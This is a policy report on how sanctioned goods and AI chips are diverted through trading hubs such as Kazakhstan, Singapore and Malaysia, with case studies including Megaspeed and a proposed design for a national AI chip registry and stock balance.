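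The results differed between types of goods. Russia had the most trouble replacing integrated circuits, which few companies make. Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of these circuits, but the monthly value of its shipments hardly matched what Dutch suppliers alone had sold before the war. Supplies of bearings and optical parts, which were easier to find elsewhere, probably declined little. Few companies make AI chips too, so suppliers may have more control over them than over most goods that pass through a hub.

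Much of the evidence about individual hubs concerns sudden increases in trade. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as direct exports to Russia collapsed. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted growing demand for European maritime navigation equipment in landlocked Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Kazakhstan's exports of priority goods to Russia rose by more than 400 percent in 2022, according to Odessa Journal's summary of a report by a Washington research centre.

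| Country | Sign of rerouting | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Priority exports to Russia up more than 400% in 2022 | Some priority flows reportedly rose again in 2025 | Odessa Journal |
| Kyrgyzstan | Almost €1 million of EU maritime navigation equipment in January 2024 | Some priority flows to Russia reportedly rose in 2025 | Carnegie Endowment; Odessa Journal |
| Armenia | €6.5 million of the same equipment in January 2024 | No comparable later figure | Carnegie Endowment |
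| Türkiye | Imports of EU aircraft parts up by a third, to €12.7 million | Too much legitimate trade to isolate re-exports | Carnegie Endowment; Risinger and colleagues |
| UAE | About 5% of Russia's priority imports in 2023 | No product-level data | Risinger and colleagues |
| India | $137 million of electronic and navigation goods to Russia in August 2024 | $7 million in September 2024 | Risinger and colleagues |
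| Malaysia | $20 million of bearings, optics and similar goods to Russia in August 2024 | Under $1 million a month in most of 2025 | Risinger and colleagues |
| Thailand | A record $32 million of priority goods to Russia in February 2025 | No later data | Risinger and colleagues |

Some of these signs are weaker than others. The UAE and Türkiye have large airlines, so they could have bought more aircraft parts for those airlines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Trade With Former Soviet Republics Rising as Kremlin Influence Declines* reports that Armenia's total trade with Russia quintupled between 2020 and 2024, but that total is not limited to priority goods.

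In May 2023 Javorcik (2023) estimated that new flows through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan equalled only 5 to 10 percent of the fall in direct EU and British exports to Russia, although the share was rising and was already very high for dozens of products. *Monitoring of Russia's Economic Outlook* (2025), from the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research institute, found that European deliveries to the three countries were still well above their 2021 level for most major goods.

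### Goods that never arrived

Kyrgyz customs could have stopped only some of these shipments, because many of the goods never reached Kyrgyzstan. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) compared EU and British records of exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with those countries' import records. About half of the "abnormal" exports in 2022 and 2023, those above the usual level, never appeared in the import records. These goods apparently entered Russia in transit and stayed there.

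Training officials in the supposed destination would do little about goods that never arrive there. Officials in the exporting country would have to notice that nobody had confirmed the goods' arrival. Comparing export and arrival records could also reveal missing AI chips, but only if both governments kept records detailed enough to match.

Goods that reach Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan can continue to Russia without a customs inspection, because all three countries belong to the Eurasian Economic Union. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* describes how these open borders help make Central Asia a back door into Russia. EXBS was working in both countries by 2004, but training officers to search cargo is of limited use at a border with no customs post.

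To get around this problem, Kazakhstan's government announced an online system in 2023 to track goods from entry to exit. In principle this is similar to a chip record, since officials could match each arrival with a later sale or departure. But it would depend heavily on companies entering accurate information, because customs officers don't inspect goods on the way to Russia.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Kazakhstan's tracking system worked. When Risinger and colleagues published their study in April 2026, the country had not reported detailed exports for any month after February 2024. If the system made a large difference, the government could easily have proved it by publishing the figures. It may have had other reasons for the delay, but a tracking system does little for a country's credibility if nobody else can see the results.

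This problem affects all the trade evidence. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so analysts have to add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. Governments under pressure over these sales have a reason to hide them. In July 2026 the KSE Institute (2026) still had no data for the UAE and only partial data for Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The countries it covered accounted for 97 to 98 percent of Russia's total imports, but the gaps include several of the hubs that matter most for priority goods.

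### Did the flows fall or move?

Russia gets fewer priority goods than before the war, but new routes have repeatedly opened. India's sales of these goods to Russia rose sharply in early 2024, Malaysia's peaked that August, and Thailand's reached their record in February 2025, after the Indian and Malaysian peaks. The goods were partly different, so it isn't clear that the same buyers moved from one country to the next. Still, officials who look only at their own hub's figures could easily mistake a change of route for a fall in smuggling.

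Russian policy also affects the figures. The country's "parallel import" scheme lets companies bring in Western goods without the trademark owner's consent. *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that these imports fell by 45 percent to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. The total includes consumer goods such as phones. The Moscow Times also reported that Russia had removed cosmetics from the scheme and that, late in the year, President Putin ordered tighter checks on goods coming through Kazakhstan. So if less trade passed through Kazakhstan in late 2025, Russian customs officers may be more responsible than Kazakh ones.

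Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are EXBS graduates that had met the program's standards by 2006. Risinger and colleagues found that they were among the countries least likely to cut their sales to Russia immediately, and among the most likely to redirect priority goods to other members of Russia's customs union. But Finland and Sweden behaved similarly, so proximity to Russia probably explains the pattern better than weak export controls do. The redirected sales are also only grounds for suspecting diversion, since some of the goods may have stayed in the countries the sellers named.

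### Assistance or sanctions threats?

The clearest evidence that threats reduce diversion comes from India. In December 2023 an American executive order exposed foreign banks to sanctions if they handled payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. India's sales of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods to Russia nevertheless rose from between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy US treasury secretary reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat. Sales reached $137 million in August, perhaps because traders were completing existing orders, and then fell by 95 percent in a month.

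A single drop after a single letter doesn't prove that the threat caused the drop, and Risinger and colleagues give some weight to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. But assistance is a poor explanation for such a sudden change. No training course works in a month, and India wasn't short of expertise, as it now helps to train other countries' officials. The threat also bypassed the export control system, because a bank can refuse a payment without a new law, a licensing office or a trained customs officer.

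The United States gave similar warnings to Central Asian governments, and Risinger and colleagues report that behaviour changed there too. The gaps in Kazakhstan's data make it hard to know how large the change was or how long it lasted. Flows of some priority goods from the region reportedly rose again in 2025, which suggests that warnings may have to be repeated to keep working.

Malaysia is harder to explain. It had received American help since at least 2005 and had an export control law from 2010, yet its sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia grew during the war and then collapsed. The growth shows that having a law wasn't enough to prevent this trade. The collapse came soon after India's, so pressure on banks could have caused both, but the trade figures alone don't show whether Malaysian officials, banks or the sellers ended the trade.

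This test is partly unfair to the assistance programs. EXBS and EU P2P mainly taught governments to control goods for weapons of mass destruction, and most of the priority goods are more ordinary. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also never joined the restrictions on Russia, and Odessa Journal noted that companies there could resell Western electronics to Russia legally under local rules. An officer who let such a shipment pass might have been applying the law exactly as EXBS had taught. A similar difficulty arises when the United States wants a hosting state to enforce American restrictions on AI chips that the state hasn't adopted.

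Singapore was the only country in Southeast Asia that chose to join the restrictions. It could apply them through its existing licensing system. Risinger and colleagues found that direct sales of priority goods to Russia from participating countries had practically disappeared. Foreign training may have improved Singapore's system, but Singapore could afford to run it without help. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what the same training would achieve in a country with less money or less willingness to restrict trade.

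## How have AI chips been lost track of in trading hubs?

Singapore already had the laws and officials it needed to restrict trade with Russia, yet its police have spent almost two years trying to find out where some American servers went. The servers left Singapore for Malaysia, and authorities in Malaysia, Indonesia and the United States are now looking for AI chips too. In the public cases, somebody usually had a record of the servers at one point on their journey, such as a manufacturer's record of who ordered them or a customs declaration. But nobody seems to have had a reliable record that continued to the final user.

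Much of the evidence consists of allegations. The Singapore defendants are awaiting a verdict, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the largest case, had become public by late November 2026.

### The Singapore fraud charges

The Singapore investigation started with an anonymous tip that servers which might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and possibly further, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, and by 13 November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

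The central charges concern what the buyers told the manufacturers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), in The Straits Times, reports that three executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for a firm named Luxuriate Your Life, and that the firm would keep the servers and lease them to other companies.

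The manufacturers therefore had a record of the end user, but it came from the buyer and, if the charges are right, was false from the start. Confirmation from the data centre where the servers were installed might have revealed this, but nothing in the charges suggests that the manufacturers had any.

The latest charges concern 917 servers that two other companies allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, a common configuration, that would be about 7,300 chips. The police say that the man who helped run both companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from fraud. This charge is about how the companies acquired the servers, so proving it wouldn't establish where the servers are now.

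Singapore is prosecuting these cases as fraud because it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Fraud can still carry a prison term of up to 20 years, but the law applies only if somebody lied. A buyer who truthfully told Super Micro that it would resell the servers in Malaysia wouldn't have committed this offence, even if the Malaysian customer later sent them to China.

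Sales figures don't reliably show how many chips are in a trading hub either. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Nvidia billed many more sales to businesses in Singapore, but those goods never entered the country. Anyone who used Nvidia's invoices to count the chips in Singapore would count far too many.

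### Megaspeed and two separate investigations

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It became the centre of a political crisis in November 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned later that month. By then, the United States had extended its licence requirements for AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries.

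Ang reported an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. This could refer to chips smuggled into China, chips in Malaysia that Chinese customers used over the internet, or both. Such remote use was generally legal until the new US rule. Only the chips smuggled into China would be missing from a Malaysian data centre.

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the previous two years. This figure and the earlier one may cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict.

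Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), the company welcomed "appropriate scrutiny" and promised to show that it operated responsibly. It has also hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, which could help settle the matter if the lawyers publish serial numbers and locations that someone else can check.

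The US and Singaporean governments both suspected Megaspeed long before the scandal, but they investigated separately. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Singapore's police and customs service began theirs in February 2025. Singapore says it didn't learn of the US interest in Megaspeed until BIS officers came to carry out an end-use check on 24 June 2025, about four months into its own investigation.

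In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, but this couldn't recover the chips Megaspeed already had or show where they were.

The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Singapore police wanted to know whether they had then continued to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared. To find out, the police needed to compare the declarations Singapore held with records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up.

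Super Micro was the most important American source, and Singapore says the company gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that by November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

Singapore had an interest in making this complaint, since American politicians were blaming it for the smuggling. American prosecutors may have had good reasons to protect evidence in their own criminal investigation. But the US departments' joint statement a few days later didn't mention the request. If Singapore's account is accurate, a hub asked for the manufacturer's records to trace a shipment and couldn't get them, even though the exporting state wanted the same smugglers caught.

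In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly understating her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Officials will now, by default, refuse licences to supply these companies with goods covered by US export rules. The department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology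 company Alibaba, which says that it never diverted restricted chips. The next day, Singapore's prime minister said that his country's investigation of Megaspeed would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Empty racks in Indonesia

Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary. They found server racks but no AI chips, according to an anonymous senior official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The racks appeared never to have been unpacked. The official said the FBI had requested the inquiry, but *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026) described a joint search by the police and the FBI.

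The unused racks suggest that nobody installed chips at that site. They don't show whether the chips reached Indonesia and went elsewhere, or never arrived. It isn't clear which site the police inspected. Megaspeed uses another company's office in Jakarta, an unlikely place for thousands of servers, and rents space in an industrial estate 45 kilometres away, where they would be more likely. With a record of arrivals and delivery addresses, the police would have known which building to search and what they should find there.

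The same official also said that most of the Nvidia hardware bought by Megaspeed companies had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account that the servers went to Malaysia, unless they continued to Indonesia or the two governments were tracing different shipments.

Smugglers probably could not have moved most of the hardware by private jet. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, and a large business jet can carry about three tonnes, or 23 servers. At $400,000 per server, $4.8 billion would buy 12,000 servers, enough to fill more than 500 flights. Smugglers could have reduced the weight by removing the chips from the servers, or used jets for only a few shipments. The allegation comes from one anonymous official and still needs better evidence, such as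 flight records or serial numbers of chips found in China.

### Malaysia's search for the same chips

Malaysia's government has struggled to give a clear answer about Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

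Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described these visits as regular monitoring. Without a record of arrivals, officials couldn't tell from such visits whether any servers were missing.

Communication between governments seems to have been poor here as well. Singapore says it sought information from the United States and other destinations, and it had traced the servers as far as Malaysia. Yet Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if Singaporean police had asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, or hadn't yet asked them at all. On 19 November a deputy trade minister told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for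 illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

Investors couldn't find out where the chips were either. YTL Power, which owns a data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days as investors tried to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. A public record of who held the chips might have confined the damage to companies that did business with Megaspeed.

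After the blacklisting, the data centre operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This was a sensible response for a company that depends on American chips, but it could make the chips in Speedmatrix's servers harder to trace. If Speedmatrix has to remove the servers from DayOne's buildings, it could move them to another Malaysian data centre without an export permit.

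### Thirty servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs intercepted one shipment before it left the country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). On 15 October 2026 officers inspected cargo in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, which the shipper had declared as electrical or electronic components. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the required permit.

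Customs officials believe a smuggling syndicate sent the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions at their next destination. The officials have not named that destination, and their public statements do not prove that it was China.

The shipment had a false customs declaration and no permit. Officers found this out by opening the cargo, but it is unclear whether a tip, a risk-screening rule or luck led them to open it. The Malaysian firm that handled the shipment is assisting the investigation.

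Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June when officers seized 72 servers at the same free trade zone. The goods in the five cases were worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The syndicate kept trying after losing the 72 servers, which suggests that it expected some shipments to get through.

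The permit rule probably helped. Without it, a smuggler might have declared the servers honestly and sent them on without breaking Malaysian law. The rule made honest paperwork risky for smugglers, and false paperwork gave customs another reason to seize the cargo. An import licence might not have helped, because goods that stay in a free trade zone often don't count as imports.

### What Malaysia's rules made visible

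Malaysia announced its permit rule on 14 July 2025, using section 12 of its 2010 strategic trade law. It needed this catch-all clause because AI chips weren't on its own control list. The clause requires anyone who plans to export, transship or transit the goods to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Applicants for Malaysian strategic trade permits normally also have to supply a statement from the end user and documents describing the goods and the sale.

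Thirty days gives officials enough time to investigate a buyer, but it is a long delay for cargo that would otherwise spend a day at an airport. The rule therefore gives even a trader with a legitimate customer a reason to use another route. Officials also have to verify the end-user statement, since the Singapore defendants are accused of lying about the end user.

Malaysia's permits cover only chips that are declared when they leave the country, and it doesn't require a licence to import AI chips. Officials can use customs declarations to estimate how many arrive, as the trade ministry is now trying to do. But customs services classify goods by broad tariff codes, so an AI server may have the same code as an ordinary one.

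Malaysia also did not require data centres to disclose who used their chips. Industry sources estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity served the Chinese market, according to Teoh. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. Nvidia may therefore have known more than the Malaysian government about who used some of the chips in Malaysia.

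The data centre law that Malaysia is considering could change this. It would let the government monitor how operators use high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). How useful the law would be for keeping a record of chips would depend on whether operators had to report each arrival and transfer, or only answer questions when officials asked.

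The ministry plans to notify all 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements once Washington officially communicates them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Some are still under construction, but officials could start by visiting the working sites and counting the chips there. They would miss any chips in a warehouse or in a company's own server room.

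### Rules in the other three states

None of the other Southeast Asian states covered by the US rule of November 2026 is known to have a permit like Malaysia's.

| State | General law on dual-use exports | Rules on AI chips | Response in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Since 2010 | Permit for US-origin chips to leave or pass through; no import licence | Reviewing possible re-exports; considering a data centre law |
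| Singapore | Since 2002 | Licences for goods on its own control list; no enforcement of other countries' unilateral controls | Continuing its fraud investigations; discussing the rule with US officials |
| Thailand | Since 2019 | No specific permit known | Promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres |
| Indonesia | None known | No specific permit known | Reviewing the US rule and consulting industry |

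The number of known cases in a country is a poor guide to how much diversion happens there. Singapore has brought the most charges partly because its police investigated an anonymous tip and could use a strong fraud law. Although Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary is on the Entity List, Thailand has no comparable public case, perhaps because there was nothing to find or because officials did not look closely.

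Indonesia has one advantage over Malaysia because much of its data centre capacity is still planned or under construction. One joint venture in West Java was due to start assembling only 140 to 150 Nvidia chips in December 2026, according to Soeriaatmadja. Recording chips as they arrive at new sites would be much easier than reconstructing years of deliveries, as Malaysia is attempting to do.

### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

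Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their range is wide, but the estimate is still a useful starting point.

The newer cases allow a rough check, although each measures something different. The servers seized in October were worth about $400,000 each, or $50,000 per chip, assuming eight chips per server. A range of $30,000 to $60,000 per chip therefore seems reasonable for Megaspeed.

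| Evidence | Approximate number of chips | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur airport seizures, June and October 2026 | 800 | Chips that customs stopped |
| Latest Singapore charges | 7,300 | Chips in servers that allegedly came from fraud; final location not established |
| Megaspeed allegation of $7.5 billion | 125,000–250,000 | Chips that allegedly went to Chinese firms, possibly including some they used remotely |
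| Grunewald and Fist's model | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Chips smuggled into China in 2024 |

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake because they cover different years and some of the same servers could appear in more than one row. The seized chips didn't reach their buyers, so they count as attempted rather than successful diversions.

American prosecutions provide another check. The Department of Justice says that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". If this includes at least $2 billion worth of AI chips, that is more than 33,000 chips even at $60,000 each. A total in the low tens of thousands over several years therefore looks too small, provided that the charges are accurate and most of the chips reached China. An estimate of 10,000 for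 2024 alone could still be right.

The uncertainty about Megaspeed is much larger. If all $7.5 billion worth of its chips went to China, it alone would have moved about as many as the median estimate for all smugglers in 2024, though probably over a longer period. If investigators find most of the chips in Malaysian data centres, the case would add little to the total number smuggled. The difference could be more than 100,000 chips. Two years after the US investigation began, no government has publicly said where the chips are.

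## What would a state's record of AI chips need to contain?

Megaspeed's chips are hard to trace partly because nobody had to record each move when it happened. Other investigators have had the same problem. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over an alleged scheme to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases investigators reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips.

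A chip record would collect the same information at the time. To keep one, a government has to decide what to count, what to write down about each item and which events should change its entry.

### Chips, trays and racks

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack-sized AI server with 18 trays of four AI chips each, or 72 chips in all. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling, describes one manufacturer that brings the trays from Taiwan to Mexico, assembles the racks there and ships them to the United States. If a Mexican official counted items, they would record 18 arrivals and one departure for each rack, and conclude that 17 items had stayed in Mexico. Counting chips instead would show 72 arriving and 72 leaving.

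The chip is therefore the best unit. But officials rarely see a bare chip, so the record should link each one to its board or tray, its server and its rack. A customs officer can then count crates and use the record to work out how many chips they contain. The definition of a chip also has to cover chips made of several pieces of silicon. Each AI chip in a GB300 joins two pieces in one package, so a ministry that counted pieces would get twice the total of one that counted packages.

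The government must also choose which models to include. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule mostly copies the American definition, which uses performance thresholds. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it leaves out some chips with a TPP (the performance score that control lists use) below 4,800 if they aren't designed or marketed for data centres. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a nonprofit international register of AI chips, argues for a broad definition at the start, because removing chips from a register later is easier than tracing ones that it left out. It also warns that manufacturers can design around a definition, as Nvidia did when it developed the H800 and H20 for China. A hosting state could avoid much of this trouble by recording every chip that is under export controls in any of its main supplier countries. Recording a chip is much less burdensome than licensing it, so including too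 many does less harm.

### What to write down about each chip

| Field | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model | Work out which licence rules apply |
| Serial numbers of the chip or board and the server | Tell whether the chip in front of them is the one that arrived |
| Owner | Find out who can sell it |
| Operator | Find out who runs it and can open the server |
| Site, including the room and rack | Go and look |
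| Date and type of the last event | See how old the information is |
| Licence reference, or "none" | Match the chip with a foreign or domestic permission |

Serial numbers are the most important field, because totals can match even when the chips are different. Suppose an operator secretly sends 500 new chips to China and replaces them with 500 cheap old ones. The total would stay the same, but the serial numbers would no longer match the record. Most manufacturers already give their AI chips serial numbers, as *OHGOOD* points out, so a government wouldn't have to invent its own system.

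The chips' owner and operator are often different companies, and neither necessarily owns the building. Speedmatrix, for example, was a tenant. If a record named only the building's owner, officials wouldn't know whom to ask about the servers after a tenant moved them out.

The licence field needs "none" as an option, because a record built from licences would leave out unlicensed goods. Those goods accounted for most of the bad end-use results in GAO's audit.

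*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much more ambitious aims than export control, contains a similar list of fields. Governments would report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the AI chips in the clusters that the treaty covers, as well as the interconnects that link chips so that they can work on one task. Interconnect data would help a hosting state or its suppliers tell whether someone was building a machine large enough to train an advanced model, but the state doesn't need it to find a missing server.

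A government that is new to tracking chips would do better to record the hardware before it tries to record what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a basic register in which data centre operators list their workloads, and concludes that an operator could probably falsify it. An official can check a serial number by looking at a label, but has no equally simple way to check an entry such as "weather model, 2,000 chips".

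### Events that change the record

| Event | Effect on the national total | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Up | Serial numbers, supplier, importer, first site |
| Installation | None | Server, rack and date |
| In-country transfer | None | Old and new owner, operator or site |
| Repair swap | None once both halves are complete | Serial numbers of the old and new parts |
| Re-export | Down | Recipient, destination and permit |
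| Scrapping | Down after proof of destruction | Who destroyed the chip, when and how |
| Loss or theft | None until officials have investigated | Date, last known site and police report |

Recording installation would reveal chips that arrive and are never used. If an importer reported 2,000 chips three months ago and has installed none of them, an official can ask to see them.

Repairs will produce the most paperwork. When a chip fails, a technician usually removes the whole board and the manufacturer sends another. If 5 percent of 64,000 chips needed replacing each year, there would be 3,200 swaps, or about nine a day. Each swap is also an opportunity for fraud, because a working chip can leave the country labelled as faulty. The record should therefore treat a swap as two linked events, so that the old serial number stays open until the manufacturer confirms receipt of the part.

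Scrapping is open to the same abuse. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips still count as working chips until an international body certifies their destruction. A national government could apply this rule with its own inspectors.

It is safer to keep lost chips in the expected stock and list them separately as unaccounted for. If operators could subtract lost chips from the total, the figures would always add up, and an operator who had sold 600 chips to a smuggler could hide the sale by reporting them lost.

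### The balance

These events feed into the year-end balance, where retirements are chips that someone has scrapped with proof:

expected stock = opening stock + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a country starts the year with 20,000 chips, imports 50,000, exports 5,000 and retires 1,000. It should have 20,000 + 50,000 − 5,000 − 1,000 = 64,000 at the end of the year.

A state's record of AI chips needs to include transfers within the country, even though they don't change the national total. Suppose two operators, A and B, hold all the chips in the country, and A sells 5,000 of its chips to B in December. The total stays the same, but 5,000 chips move from A's holdings to B's.

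| | Operator A | Operator B | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Imports | +30,000 | +20,000 | +50,000 |
| Exports | −3,000 | −2,000 | −5,000 |
| Retirements | −600 | −400 | −1,000 |
| Expected stock before the sale | 38,400 | 25,600 | 64,000 |
| In-country transfer | −5,000 | +5,000 | 0 |
| Expected stock after the sale | 33,400 | 30,600 | 64,000 |

If A sells 5,000 chips to B and nobody records the sale, inspectors who visit A will find the chips missing and may suspect smuggling. Worse, if A really had smuggled the chips, it could claim to have sold them to B, and officials would have to visit B's sites to disprove it. Both companies should therefore report every transfer. If only one reports a sale, officials then have a reason to investigate straight away.

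The opening stock is a weak point in the balance. A government that starts a record in 2027 has to ask companies what they already hold, and it has few ways to check their answers. If companies declared 20,000 chips but actually held 22,000, the formula would still give 64,000. Inspectors could find exactly 64,000 chips at the declared sites and miss the other 2,000 at an undeclared one.

Global figures suggest that the opening count could be hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers should do much better, although it is still easier to learn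 who bought chips than which building they are in.

The record needs entries for exports and transfers. Without them, officials can calculate how many fewer chips a company has than it imported, but can't explain the difference. Megaspeed, for example, may have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The company could have smuggled chips on a large scale, but it could also have sold some of them or put them in a warehouse or another country's data centres.

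### Why customs data aren't enough

Customs services already record goods that arrive and leave, but the first obstacle to building the balance from their data is that tariff codes do not separate AI chips from other equipment. Customs services almost everywhere use the Harmonized System (HS), an international list that gives each type of product a six-digit code. In its ruling on the GB300, U.S. Customs and Border Protection put both the trays and the finished rack under 8471.50, a code for processing units that also covers ordinary servers. AI chips can also arrive under at least two other codes, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover other computer units and computer parts. A ministry that added up everything under the three codes would count a lot of equipment that has nothing to do with AI.

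Customs declarations also give values and weights, but these are poor substitutes for a serial number. In the Mexican example, the manufacturer adds cooling, power and network equipment to the trays, so the rack leaves the country heavier and more valuable than the trays that arrived, though the number of chips is the same. If 100 servers arrive in March and 100 similar ones leave in June, the declarations don't show whether they are the same servers.

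Researchers who look for diversion in trade data depend on shippers to describe the goods honestly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than 300 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips that the trade documents named, and says its figures almost certainly understate the problem.

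Chips in transit or in a free trade zone, like the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport, can also leave without a full import declaration, so a chip record should start when the goods land, whatever their legal status. Officials could list transit cargo separately, with a deadline for it to leave. If 240 chips arrive on a Monday with an onward flight on Thursday, and nobody has reported their departure by Friday, officials should look for them.

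### Could new tariff codes help?

The next edition of the HS, which the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains, takes effect on 1 January 2028 and will add 428 six-digit codes. The WCO's summary, *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, describes new codes for vaccines, dietary supplements and drinking straws, but not for AI chips or servers. Unless the smaller changes include such a code, the next opportunity to add one may be around 2033, since the WCO normally revises the list every five years.

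The same revision shows what such a code could do. It separates hazardous plastic waste, waste that needs the importing country's prior consent and other plastic waste, to match the categories in the Basel Convention on waste shipments. Freight News' *HS 2028 introduces new tariff subheadings for plastic waste movements* explains that when controlled goods share a code with uncontrolled ones, customs services and companies have to run a second system alongside the tariff, which costs money and makes prosecutions harder. AI chips now have this problem. Malaysia notified its permit rule to the World Trade Organization in July 2026, but the published entry (WTO, 2026) gives only "00" and a description in words where the form asks for tariff codes. A customs computer therefore can't pick out the chips by code alone.

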